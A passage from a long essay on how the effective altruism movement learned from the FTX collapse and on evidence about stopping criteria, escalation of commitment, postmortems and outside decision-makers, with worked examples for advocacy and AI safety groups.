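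Robinson rejected the idea that October. He noted that the Mintz investigation and related work had already cost over $750,000 in legal fees, and that journalists and the courts had uncovered a great deal. He thought people with new information might talk only if the investigator kept their names and the details out of the report, which would give readers little reason to trust it. He also thought sceptics would not believe an investigator from inside the movement, and an outsider would struggle to understand it.

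These are good reasons to doubt that an investigation could have established who was to blame. They are weaker reasons not to study why warnings had so little effect, because such a study could be useful without naming anyone. Robinson distinguished the two aims but thought an investigation would probably fail at both. By then he was running the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose conduct any investigator would have had to examine.

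### Repairs and changes of belief

Argyris would have called many of the reforms single-loop learning, because they corrected faults in how the organizations worked without changing their aims. Both Effective Ventures boards changed completely, although some members left for reasons unrelated to FTX. The charities hired their first chief executives and more experienced finance staff, and began asking trustees to declare conflicts of interest before each vote. They also started checking the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000. Finally, the boards decided to turn every project into an independent organization and close Effective Ventures.

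MacAskill questioned some of the beliefs behind the old arrangements. He now thinks people should assume effective altruists are about as likely as anyone else to commit crimes, unless evidence suggests otherwise. He had been too quick to trust anyone who seemed to share his goals. He also wants the movement to emphasize common-sense morality more and to follow rules more strictly than other people do.

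He compared this to driving at 30 miles per hour in a 30 zone where everyone else does 35. One reader objected that Bankman-Fried had been doing 60. On this view, effective altruists' own conduct had mostly been fine, and the lesson was to stop reckless colleagues, which takes courage.

| Weakness in 2022 | Repair | Change of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees worked for a major donor | New boards and regular declarations of interest | Professional experience should count for more, and shared values for less |
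| Projects relied on one man's promises | Donor checks, reserves and limits on spending | Effective altruists are not especially honest, and fraud is fairly common |
| One crisis threatened a dozen projects | Separate organizations | Nobody should lead the whole movement |

Some of the new beliefs are less settled than the reforms. MacAskill argued for decentralization after the collapse, but by April 2024 he was leaning towards having the Centre for Effective Altruism manage the movement, because he thought nobody would otherwise do work that benefits everyone.

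Robinson's belief in professional experience also met contrary evidence. A commenter who had shared it listed every major problem they knew of at Effective Ventures and noted whether experts from outside the movement had helped. To the commenter's dismay, the outsiders had done worse about as often as they had done better. A second person tried the same exercise and got similarly mixed results. A third objected that this was a poor test if the experts had arrived only after insiders had created the problem. Robinson replied that he wanted organizations to value expertise somewhat more than they did, and agreed that other qualities sometimes matter more. Nobody published the lists, but this is a rare case of people checking a lesson from the crisis against what had happened.

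Robinson doubts that the donor checks introduced after FTX's collapse would have exposed the company, because the charity's screening tool relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct. The checks could still catch a donor whose record is already public, or make staff more willing to turn down someone whose character worries them.

### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Defenders of the leaders say almost nobody foresaw the fraud. Professional investors had put money into FTX, and in March 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave only a 1.3 percent chance that FTX would fail to repay customers that year. The defenders argue that if the fraud was that hard to predict, its discovery is no reason to change much.

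However, an unlikely event can still be strong evidence. Suppose someone thinks the movement is equally likely to vet its big donors well or badly. If the chance of a disaster like FTX is 1 percent with good vetting and 5 percent with bad vetting, the disaster raises the probability of bad vetting from 50 to 83 percent. If the chances are instead 4 and 5 percent, because clever fraudsters fool nearly everyone, the probability rises only to 56 percent. The defence depends less on how rare the disaster was than on whether better checks would have prevented it or reduced the damage.

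In 2018, several managers left Alameda after trying to buy Bankman-Fried out. Some of those involved told MacAskill that Bankman-Fried was reckless, managed people badly and preferred to double down when he could have accepted a lower return. They expected Alameda to fail. When Alameda and FTX made a fortune instead, MacAskill concluded that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Many of the critics had changed their minds too. Some later traded on FTX or worked with the Future Fund, and one wrote of having "conceded epistemic defeat".

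FTX's success was good evidence against the prediction that the business would fail soon, but poor evidence that Bankman-Fried had become careful. Suppose 100 traders each stake everything they own on three double-or-nothing bets in a row, with a 60 percent chance of winning each one. About 22 of them will end up eight times as rich and look brilliant, even though they were no more careful than the 78 who lost everything.

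People disagree about how serious the warnings were. MacAskill remembers complaints about management and risk. A reader of his post quoted a TIME report that the departing colleagues had also accused Bankman-Fried of lying to investors. One of the managers who left then checked the agenda for their resignation meeting and found no mention of an undisclosed loss that other accounts treated as central. Investigating what leaders heard, and when, while memories were fresh might have settled the disagreement.

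In November 2021, another forum user estimated a 10 percent yearly risk that FTX would lose customers' money, mainly through hacks or bad investments. The user told someone else about several worrying signs, then forgot most of them. In March 2022 the user lowered the estimate to 5 percent, and later lost savings in the bankruptcy.

MacAskill thinks pooling people's opinions of Bankman-Fried would have helped only a little. Knowing that FTX had no working board, no risk department and no chief financial officer would have helped much more, and a charity can ask a large donor about such things without suspecting a crime. People could also have seen the danger in spending promised money, or in relying on two fortunes for about 85 percent of the movement's funding, without foreseeing fraud. The 85 percent figure comes from a November 2022 reform proposal summarised by Longterm Wiki. Even without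 fraud, FTX could have failed when cryptocurrency prices fell. The defence that the movement could not have foreseen the crime is therefore fairly persuasive, but it does much less to excuse how exposed the movement was.

### New money in 2026

The legal reasons for silence have weakened. *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired* (Molly, 2024) reports that the two-year limit on claims against people and groups that had received FTX grants ran out in November 2024. Anyone who still says nothing may have other good reasons, such as privacy or distress.

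The movement's finances have recovered. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* reports that the head of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, said it had taken "a hit from FTX" and more than recovered. The movement's reputation is under attack again, this time over AI. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's accusations that the movement promotes AI "doom". Neither the recovery nor the attacks show much about what the movement learned, since donors may have returned simply because they had more money.

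How the movement handles its next large fortune is a better test. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued those pledges at $37.8 billion, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever donated. *Most donors get risk wrong*, a 2026 forum post, gives a later company valuation of $965 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $97 billion if the founders' stakes have not shrunk. The post warns that many employees of AI companies hold most of their wealth in a single volatile stock, and that money the movement is partly counting on could change greatly in value within days.

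Nothing suggests that this wealth comes from fraud. But the movement could again come to depend on one company, and many AI safety groups might need money from people whose fortunes rise with the business those groups are supposed to scrutinise. jenn complained in December 2025 that the community had only just begun to debate the effects of sudden wealth when FTX collapsed, and had never finished the debate. At least some members now raise the danger before the money arrives. Reserves, a wider range of donors and refusals of conditional gifts would be stronger evidence of a changed belief than more essays.

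In September 2026 the charity Manifund tested how far the movement's attitude to trust had changed by announcing that it had hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Alameda, who had pleaded guilty to fraud and served a prison sentence. She had already worked there for two months under the name "Carol", publishing articles and helping users. Manifund's chief executive, Austin Chen, wrote in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) that he believed in redemption, felt indebted to the Future Fund and still admired many aspects of FTX.

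Robinson replied that Ellison had not done the work needed to regain the community's trust, and that the Centre for Effective Altruism would stop giving Manifund a platform, such as a recruiting booth at its events. *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* (Toon, 2026) reports that Chen wondered in public whether this "might be lights out for Manifund". The centre had become more willing to act on doubts about someone's judgment than the movement had been before 2022. But this was an easy case, because Ellison's crimes were public and Manifund did not fund the centre.

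## Setting success and stopping criteria in advance

Ellison had pleaded guilty, so nobody at the Centre for Effective Altruism had to argue about what she did. Organizations seldom have such clear facts about their own projects, and the people who interpret a disappointing result usually have a reason to want the project to continue. An organization can guard against this by agreeing on a stopping criterion, or kill criterion, before it knows the result. It can also agree on a success criterion, a result that will count as evidence that the project is working, so that nobody can later pick whichever result turned out well.

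Setting success and stopping criteria in advance is common advice, but few experiments have tested it, and their results are mixed. How well it works depends a good deal on who sets the criteria and what people have agreed to do if the project misses them.

### What a usable criterion contains

The campaign group in the earlier example, which wants meetings with at least five of 40 legislators by June, has a measure, a threshold and a date. It also needs to decide who will judge the result, what it will do if it misses the target, and how the criterion can be revised. Otherwise, if four legislators agree and a fifth sends an assistant, the organisers will be tempted to count the assistant, and even if they don't, they won't have settled what happens next.

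| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Meetings in person with legislators on a fixed list of 40 |
| Threshold | Five |
| Date | 30 June |
| Judge | A board member who did not plan the campaign |
| Action after a miss | No more spending on lobbying until the board votes on whether to end it |
| Revision rule | Changes only before 1 May, in writing, with the old version kept beside the new one |

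The threshold should lie between the results the group would expect from a working strategy and from a failing one. If a working campaign would get about eight meetings and a failing one about two, five is a sensible threshold. If both would get about six, the group has picked the wrong measure, because no threshold could separate them.

The revision rule is for unforeseen events. The group should be able to move its date if the prime minister calls an election in April and legislators go home to campaign, but not in late June because it has only three meetings on the list. Anthropic rewrote capability thresholds as its models approached them, which left outsiders unsure whether it was correcting the thresholds or avoiding them. A deadline for changes would remove much of that doubt.

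### Preregistration and staged funding

Scientists who preregister a study record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a researcher measures five unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. If the researcher has to name one outcome beforehand, the chance of a false positive on that outcome is only 5 percent.

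After a protest, campaigners can point to any of press coverage, new volunteers, donations, meetings or a mention in parliament as a sign of success. If each of these has an independent 30 percent chance of going well even when the strategy is failing, at least one will go well 83 percent of the time.

Companies that develop new products use staged funding for a similar purpose. *Dynamics of Project Screening in a Product Development Pipeline* (Figueiredo and Joglekar, 2007) describes a series of screens, called stages or gates, that a project passes only if its expected payoff is above a predetermined threshold. A company can therefore spend a little on many ideas and save the large sums for those that pass.

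In practice, companies often carry projects through these reviews despite ominous forecasts, as Schmidt (1996) noted in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*. *Stage-Gate Escalation* (2020) traces how this happened at the phone maker Sony Ericsson. Early on, too much was uncertain for anyone to disprove a project's business case. Later, people had better information, but they were concentrating on finishing the project and had little encouragement to update the case. When someone did revise a case downwards, the extra attention from the organization seemed to make cancellation less likely. Data from a second company showed the same three patterns.

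A group that wants its first checkpoint to work should choose something it can observe early. The claim that ministers are warming to a treaty is about as hard to disprove in the first year as a forecast of phone sales.

### Experiments on minimum targets

Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), in *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*, cite a 1979 experiment that compared limits people set in public with limits they set in private. They also cite later studies of financial budgets, which they take as a sign that people can overcome escalation, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action, if they form an intention in advance to quit.

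The best-known comparison of remedies is a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, which tested six techniques on people whose investment had gone badly. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, summarises the results.

| Technique | What the decision makers did or learned | Further investment after bad results |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough decision making | Outlined the advantages and disadvantages of every option | No reduction |
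| Minimum targets | Named the results below which they would change policy | Lower |
| Reduced threat | Got reassurance that eased the need to justify themselves | Lower |
| Self-diagnosticity | Learned that their decisions were a reliable sign of their abilities | No reduction |
| Process accountability | Learned that evaluators would judge how they decided | Lower |
| Outcome accountability | Learned that evaluators would judge how the first investment turned out | Higher |

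Listing pros and cons did not help, perhaps because people who want to continue can always find enough pros. The techniques that helped either reduced people's need to justify themselves or gave them a specific point at which to change course.

FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication of the original experiment, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and classes it as a failure. They followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect of accountability, then found none again with a stronger form of accountability and more participants. This weakens the case for process accountability as a way to reduce escalation. But they tested only the two kinds of accountability, so the findings on minimum targets and reduced threat still rest on the original experiment.

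*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports a less encouraging result for minimum targets. Senior executives in the study showed a strong bias towards continuing with failing products, and committing at launch to a stopping rule of their own did little to reduce it. A predetermined rule and a new decision maker each worked better, but neither removed the bias completely.

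Simonson and Staw's participants had named their own targets, so the two experiments conflict on whether self-set rules work. Differences in the people or the task may explain the conflict, but executives who write a rule may well also feel entitled to reinterpret it. According to Pala and colleagues, Boulding and his co-authors concluded that managers distort information to justify their commitment, and that the best procedures depend less on how managers interpret that information. It is safer for an AI safety group to have a funder or board set the threshold, or at least approve it.

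Pala and colleagues' own experiment suggests some kinds of information can help. They asked business students to imagine being on the board of a supermarket chain and strongly supporting a discount strategy. After writing down why the strategy was good, the students invested an average of about €760,000 out of a possible €1 million. Then they learned that it was doing badly and decided how much to invest again. Those with no help invested €624,000, those given a list of important factors to monitor invested €489,000, and those given a diagram of how the factors affected each other invested €433,000.

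Only the diagram group differed clearly from the students who got no help, and the analysis covered 116 of the 168 participants. But most advocacy groups already have a theory of change that they could draw as a diagram. Drawing it would also help them choose measures, because they can check each arrow from one step to the next.

### Near misses

A stopping rule can even encourage people to continue. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave business students a case about a company that makes car valves. Some students had decided to launch a new valve themselves, while others took it over from someone else. Half of each group learned that the valve needed a market share of at least 25 percent. After two years, the valve's share had fallen to 23.75 percent.

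Among students with the 25 percent minimum, 72.6 percent wanted to continue with the valve even though it had missed the minimum, compared with 50.8 percent of students without one. The effect was clear only among students who had taken the valve over, where 68.8 percent of those with the minimum continued, compared with 35.5 percent of those without it. Students who had launched the valve mostly continued either way.

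In a second experiment, the minimum was 10 percent and the result was 9.5 percent. This time the students also read that the company should end the project if it fell below the minimum. Even so, 60 percent of those who had the rule voted to continue.

Liang's explanation is that people treat the minimum as a goal in itself, and being close to a goal makes them want to keep going. Students may also have taken the minimum as a sign of what the company considered acceptable. A share of 23.75 percent looks poor compared with an ambitious sales plan but nearly adequate compared with a minimum of 25 percent. Under either explanation, it helps to decide beforehand what happens if a result falls just short of the minimum. For example, the group with four meetings out of five should already know whether that counts as a miss.

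The students could also ignore the rule without consequences. Companies may not even set a stopping rule, since Liang cites research by Sarangee and colleagues in which no product team reported using one.

### Stopping or reviewing

Henderson and colleagues tested whether people should plan to change course after bad news or only plan to think about it. They gave 183 people at the University of Hamburg a general knowledge test. Participants chose one of three strategies for answering the questions and justified their choice in writing. Most then repeated a resolution to themselves before they began.

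Halfway through the test, participants saw a message that their results were being calculated, and they carried on. In the second half, their scores appeared either to improve or to decline. They were then told that they had done rather poorly in the first half and could switch strategy. The scores were fake and the strategies made no difference, so the experiment measured only willingness to switch.

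| Resolution before the test | Switched after a decline | Switched after an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% |
| Work only with the best strategy | 39% | 36% |
| The same, and switch after disappointing feedback | 58% | 57% |
| The same, and think about how the strategy has been going after disappointing feedback | 70% | 35% |

A general resolution to use the best strategy made almost no difference. An organization's promise to follow the evidence may be equally useless if nobody has said which evidence would lead to which decision. Planning to switch strategies made people more likely to do so, but they switched just as often when results had started to improve as when they were getting worse. People who had planned to review their strategy switched mainly when results were getting worse.

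These percentages are rough, because each comes from only 22 to 24 people. In another experiment, Henderson and colleagues found that time pressure made plans to switch more effective but did not help plans to review. A group that can meet calmly for an afternoon probably does best with a review, provided it has agreed to stop spending in the meantime. For a group that expects to decide during a crisis, a simple instruction to stop is more likely to work.

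### A checkpoint for a bill campaign

An invented example shows what a checkpoint is worth. Suppose a campaign to pass a bill has a 40 percent chance of working, the next stage costs $400,000, and success is worth $1 million to the organization. If the organization goes ahead with no further information, its expected net gain is 0.4 × $1,000,000 − $400,000 = $0, so continuing is no better on average than stopping.

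Now suppose the campaign can first try to find a sponsor for the bill in each of the two main parties by March. The probability that it finds both is 0.8 if the campaign is going to work and 0.3 if it is not, so the overall chance of meeting this checkpoint is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. Meeting it raises the chance that the campaign will work from 40 percent to 0.32 ÷ 0.5 = 64 percent, and missing it lowers that chance to 0.08 ÷ 0.5 = 16 percent.

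After a pass, the next stage has an expected gain of $640,000 − $400,000 = $240,000. After a miss, it has an expected loss of $400,000 − $160,000 = $240,000, so the organization should stop and lose nothing more. The chance of a pass is even, so the checkpoint is worth 0.5 × $240,000 = $120,000 in advance. The organization should pay no more than that for the checkpoint, including any cost of waiting until March.

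The checkpoint has this value only if the organisers stop after a miss. If they explain away half of all misses and carry on, they will lose an expected $240,000 in a quarter of cases, which reduces the checkpoint's value to $60,000. If they explain away every miss, the checkpoint is worth nothing, because they will go ahead either way, and they may still have spent months collecting the information.

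After a miss, the campaign's odds of success are 4 to 21, and it needs odds of 14 to 21, or a 40 percent chance, to break even. Even a true explanation for the miss therefore justifies continuing only if it is at least 3.5 times as likely to come up in a campaign that will work as in one that won't. "The senator was ill in March" is about equally likely in both, so it doesn't justify continuing. A written offer from a senator to sponsor the bill in April might.

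Repeating the test doesn't help much either. If the organisers miss the March checkpoint and pass an identical, independent one in June, the campaign's chance of working rises from 16 to only 34 percent, which is still too low. A second test is worth running only if it is more informative than the first, or if something has changed.

### A charity that tested its own programme

Evidence Action, a charity that fights poverty, followed much of this advice in its No Lean Season programme. The programme was for farmhands in rural Bangladesh, who have no field work for about three months each year. According to a news article republished by the National Christian Foundation, small trials had shown that a $20 subsidy was enough to persuade people to travel to a city for work. They sent money home and made the trip again in later years without a subsidy.

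According to its *Exited Programs*, Evidence Action committed to testing the programme in steps before deciding whether to expand it fully. The programme grew from 82 villages in 2016 to 699 in 2017, offered loans to over 40,000 labourers, and took part in a randomized trial. At the end of 2017, before the trial's results were in, the charity evaluator GiveWell named No Lean Season one of its nine top charities.

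Apolitical's *scaling what to do when the evidence disappoints* reports that the trial found no effect on migration or household income. Evidence Action suspected that it had delivered the programme badly. It could have used this as an excuse, like those in the bill example, but it planned another trial to test this. NPR's *Why This Charity Isn't Afraid To Say It Failed* (2019) reports that the charity also stopped raising money for the programme. GiveWell and Evidence Action agreed to remove it from the list of top charities, according to GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*.

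Evidence Action then ended its relationship with its local partner after allegations of financial wrongdoing, which an investigation could not corroborate. To continue No Lean Season, it would have had to rebuild the programme with another partner. It compared the cost of doing so with its other opportunities and closed the programme, stressing that it was not saying travel subsidies don't work.

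The bad trial alone did not end the programme, as a simple stopping rule would have, but it meant that Evidence Action had to justify rebuilding the programme despite disappointing evidence. Kanika Bahl, who led the charity, told Apolitical that testing at scale was how "we were able to detect that the program wasn't working". GiveWell also helped by judging the programme from outside against its own standard of cost-effectiveness. In *Evidence Action's No Lean Season*, GiveWell still thought the programme could be about as cost-effective as its other top charities if it got people to migrate. Both organizations could therefore withdraw their support without declaring the whole idea a mistake.

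### Forecasts by funders and criteria in AI safety

Funders can set criteria for their own judgment as well as for their grantees. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had staff attach probabilities to predictions about their grants, such as whether a group would hire a researcher by a certain date, and later scored the results. It is hard to judge a forecaster by one prediction. But if a funder gives 50 independent predictions a 60 percent chance each, about 30 should come true. If only 20 do, the funder has been too optimistic. Bad luck is a poor explanation, because a shortfall that large would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

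Staff might choose easy predictions or lower their estimates to look well calibrated. A grantee can also hire a researcher on schedule without making AI any safer. Forecasts like these are useful for testing whether a funder understands its grantees, but they don't replace a criterion for judging the strategy.

Published criteria in AI safety tend to lack one or more of the six parts. In the 2023 pause letter, the Future of Life Institute gave a measure and a date but did not say what it would do differently if every company ignored the request. Anthropic itself judges whether it has met the dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. 80,000 Hours promised to look for signs of failure but gave no figure for them.

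The reader who wanted 80,000 Hours to tie its focus to AI investment or test results by 2030 came closer by proposing a measure, a threshold, a date and an action. But these would have tested whether AI was arriving as fast as the charity thought, not whether its advice was getting people into useful jobs. To test that, 80,000 Hours would need a separate criterion, such as how many of the people it advised had moved into AI safety work after two years, compared with similar applicants it had turned away.

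### Easy targets, proxies and bad luck

People who set their own threshold have a reason to set it low. In the bill campaign, the organisers might settle for one sponsor from either party. They might also set it too high and demand a sponsor who chairs a major committee. The probabilities below are again invented.

| Checkpoint | Passes if the campaign will work | Passes if it will not | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
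| Any sponsor | 95% | 80% | $36,000 |
| A sponsor from each party | 80% | 30% | $120,000 |
| A sponsor who chairs a major committee | 40% | 5% | $84,000 |

The easy checkpoint is worth less than a third as much as the original, because most failing campaigns pass it. The strict checkpoint is better than the easy one, even though it would end 60 percent of the campaigns that were going to work. These results depend on the numbers used. If success were worth $3 million, it would make sense to continue the campaign even after it missed the original checkpoint, so that checkpoint would have no value.

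A measure can also stop working once people's jobs depend on it. If the organisers know that the next $400,000 depends on having two sponsors, they may recruit two legislators who will sponsor any bill. Suppose this raises a failing campaign's chance of passing the checkpoint from 30 to 70 percent. The checkpoint's value then falls from $120,000 to $24,000, even though the sponsors are real and nobody has lied. The Heinz managers did much the same when they moved shipments between years to earn their bonuses.

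Changing the measure now and then makes it harder to game, as does keeping the exact test from the people who have to pass it. But both also make it easier for the judge to pick a convenient measure afterwards, so the judge should write the test down in advance and leave it with someone else.

Even a perfect threshold will sometimes end a good project. In the original example, one in five campaigns that would have worked miss the checkpoint. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester distinguish persisting with failing projects from abandoning promising ones too early. In their experiments with innovation managers, the two mistakes had different effects on how much the managers escalated their commitment in later projects. An organization that counts only the money it lost by persisting will gradually make its criteria too strict, and it will rarely notice because it seldom learns whether the projects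 it abandoned would have worked. It could occasionally give a little money to a project that narrowly missed its threshold to see how it turns out.

### Is advocacy too unpredictable for criteria?

The political scientist Steven Teles and the policy writer Mark Schmitt think much of this approach is unsuitable for advocacy. Their 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, compared the American campaigns for health care reform and for a limit on carbon emissions. Both campaigns had years of work behind them, plenty of money and support from business. Health care reform became law in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. They wrote that the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck".

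They gave several reasons to distrust interim goals. A cause can make no visible progress for decades and then advance suddenly. A small early victory can convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem, exhaust the campaigners or alert the opposition. Opponents also adapt, so a tactic that worked once may fail later. Mass phone calls to Congress were effective until everyone organised them. A campaign can also miss its goal and still help. The push for an Equal Rights Amendment failed but led to changes through the courts.

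The bill example shows how strong this objection is. Suppose politics is so unpredictable that a campaign that will work passes the checkpoint 50 percent of the time and one that won't passes 45 percent. The checkpoint is then worth $12,000, a tenth of its original value, and almost any cost or delay would outweigh that. Groups should not decide whether to stop or continue based on such an uninformative checkpoint.

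But the same uncertainty also counts against claims of success, as with Bowen's argument about noisy results. Teles and Schmitt accept this, and warn about groups that take credit for results due to others or to luck.

Parts of a campaign are also more predictable than the final vote. Advocacy evaluators who replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review agreed that nobody can predict exactly how change will happen. They ask clients to state their assumptions at the start and check later which were wrong. PauseAI, for example, assumes that protests make politicians feel responsible. It could ask the staff of 20 legislators, before and after a large protest, whether their office had discussed the issue. If none of the offices had noticed the protest, PauseAI would have some evidence against that assumption, though the answers would not show whether a treaty was coming.

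Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* offers a more structured method, in which funders rate a campaign on nine conditions, including whether it has effective champions and good timing. The framework is meant to supplement expert judgment. Written ratings would also give a group a record to compare with its later account of why it won or lost.

Teles and Schmitt themselves advise funders to make many different bets, take a long view and judge all their grants together. Judging grants together makes criteria more useful, because luck matters less across many grants. Ten failures in a row are weak evidence of whether a programme succeeds with one grant in 20 or one in 100, but a hundred in a row would be about 60 times as likely at the lower rate. A funder could therefore set a minimum number of successes per hundred grants without ending any grant for one bad year. It would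 need to define success in advance, and a small funder might take decades to make a hundred grants.

Their most radical suggestion is to evaluate the advocates instead of their campaigns, by asking whether an organization can read changes in politics and adapt to them. They want evaluators who know politics deeply and have strong networks of trust. Such evaluators would notice things that a count of meetings would miss, but they may also be friends with the advocates and share their hopes. Effective altruism's experience with Bankman-Fried is a reason to be careful about relying on trust alone.

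A group can also set a criterion for adaptability. Before a legislative session, it could write down what it expects its opponents and allies to do, and which events would make it change tactics. After the session, an evaluator could compare the plan with what happened. If three of those events occurred and the group never changed tactics, it would have failed the test, even if its bill had passed.

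## Postmortems, outside reviewers and new decision-makers

A postmortem is a structured review of what happened, why, and what should change. It starts by comparing a campaign's plan with its results, and is supposed to stop people from misremembering what they expected. An organization can also give the next decision to someone new, who has no earlier choice to defend, or let outsiders inspect its work, since they have less reason to want good news.

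### How a postmortem works

Suppose the bill campaign in the earlier example has lost its vote. A thorough postmortem would have five steps:

1. Someone who did not run the campaign writes a timeline from emails, minutes and budgets, showing what people knew on each date.
2. The reviewer collects the predictions people made before the vote.
3. The group lists possible causes and asks, for each one, whether the bill would have passed without it.
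4. Each change the group agrees on gets one named owner and a deadline.
5. Some months later, a different person checks whether the owners made the changes and whether the changes helped.

The timeline comes first because a group that starts with causes will tend to remember the facts that fit them. Predictions have to come from old documents because people also misremember what they predicted. In a 1975 study, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union were, and later asked them to recall their answers. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. If nobody in the campaign wrote down a forecast, the budget may show what the group expected. For example, a group that had already set aside money to help enforce the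 new law probably expected to win.

In a postmortem, groups are likely to blame a failure on causes that don't challenge their theory of change. For example, a group may conclude that it started lobbying too late, which only means starting earlier next time, rather than that legislators ignore its kind of lobbying, which might end the programme. The reviewer should list at least one cause that does challenge the theory, even if nobody suggests one.

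Software engineers often hold blameless postmortems. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a form in which participants assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. The engineer whose command took a service down usually knows most about how it happened, and will say more without the risk of punishment. Google's teams also decide beforehand which events require a postmortem, such as any loss of data, so that nobody has to accuse a colleague to start one.

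There is good evidence that reviews like these improve performance, at least for tasks that people repeat. A 2013 meta-analysis by Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli, covering 46 samples and 2,136 people, found an average improvement of 0.67 standard deviations. This means the average person who had a debrief did better than about three quarters of those who did not. The effect was similar for teams and individuals, in simulations and real work, and in medical and other settings. A 2021 meta-analysis of 61 studies by Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur found an average improvement of 0.79 standard deviations.

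A surgical team or flight crew can try again soon after a debrief, and everyone can see whether it does better. A group that spends four years on a treaty campaign may never run another. These results are therefore a good reason to debrief after each meeting with a legislator, but a much weaker reason to expect a review to correct a bad strategy. Everyone can also see an outage, whereas the leaders of a failing campaign can deny that there is anything to review, and they often control the review.

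### Public lists of mistakes

Some organizations publish their errors. GiveWell's page of mistakes separates major issues from smaller ones, and includes an episode in its first year when staff promoted the charity online while concealing who they were. 80,000 Hours lists among its mistakes that it became too closely associated with "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. This strategic error affected how a generation of readers understood the charity's advice.

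These pages record more than small slips. But 80,000 Hours had already moved away from emphasizing earning to give when it called its association with earning to give a mistake. An organization can hardly list its current strategy as an error and keep following it, so an error in that strategy, which would matter most, is the least likely to be listed. Readers can learn more by checking whether the page names decisions the present leaders made, and whether any entry led the organization to move a large part of its budget.

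Operational failures are easier to publish. In August, METR (2026) described two attacks on its own systems. In March, someone stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had exposed by accident. METR believed that the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. The report is useful and was somewhat embarrassing for METR, but it did not require anyone there to ask whether evaluating AI models is a good way to reduce risk.

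### Giving the decision to someone else

In 1987 Barry Staw and Jerry Ross advised companies to replace managers midway through a project, or to have later decisions made by different people from those who made the first one. They also advised telling a competent manager whose project had failed that the original decision had been a good one at the time, so that the manager would feel less need to rescue the project.

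Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested both ideas by giving a hypothetical decision to 123 employees with managerial experience at an international engineering firm. In the scenario, the firm had authorised $100,000 to win a $1 million sale, had spent $60,000, and would probably lose the sale to a competitor. Half of the participants read that they had authorised the money themselves, and half that a predecessor had. Some then read that the decision-maker had shown good judgment, and others that the result could be seen as a disaster and the judgment had been poor.

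Participants could stop and lose $60,000, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20 percent chance of getting everything back. Continuing had an expected loss of 0.8 × $100,000 = $80,000, so stopping was the better choice.

| Who authorised the money | Continued after praise | Continued after criticism |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

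Across both kinds of feedback, 50 percent of the original managers and 45 percent of their successors continued. Changing managers helped when the feedback was kind. When it was harsh, successors continued more often than the original managers, though that difference could be due to chance. Barton and colleagues concluded that firms should keep the original managers and present disappointing results in negative terms.

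The other measure supports the opposite conclusion. Participants also named the lowest chance of success at which they would spend the $40,000. With these stakes the right answer is 40 percent, because a 60 percent chance of losing $100,000 is as bad on average as a certain loss of $60,000. Successors averaged 41 percent after praise and 40 percent after criticism. The original managers averaged 29 percent after praise and 49 percent after criticism, so they were too willing to continue after praise and too reluctant after harsh feedback. Someone who insists on 49 percent will abandon a project with a 45 percent chance of success, even though it is worth finishing. Individual answers varied widely, though, and half of the criticised successors had chosen to continue at 20 percent.

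The result complicates the case for blameless postmortems, because managers who read that their decision had been sensible were the most willing to continue with it. The experiment can't show that praise was the cause, since Barton and colleagues also worded the choice differently in the two versions, as saving $40,000 or as accepting a loss of $60,000. But it suggests letting the people who ran a project explain what happened without fear of blame, while someone else decides whether it continues.

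A successor may stay committed to a predecessor's choice. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, argued that people reinvest in their own choices mainly because they prefer them. In two experiments, participants who had not made the first choice but agreed with it reinvested about as much as those who had made it. Responsibility had no further effect once the analysis accounted for preference. In the later card-game experiments, Doerflinger and colleagues found that both preference and responsibility mattered, so responsibility may have some effect. Either way, a successor who agrees with the original choice is a weak remedy.

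Most AI safety organizations would find it hard to appoint a new decision-maker who doesn't already support the current strategy. Suppose supporters of a strategy would continue it after bad results 70 percent of the time, and doubters 30 percent. If staff are evenly divided, a successor picked at random from the staff would continue it 50 percent of the time. If nine in ten are supporters, that rises to 66 percent, close to the 70 percent for a supporter. The sunk-cost effect adds to the problem because it also influences people who had no part in the original spending.

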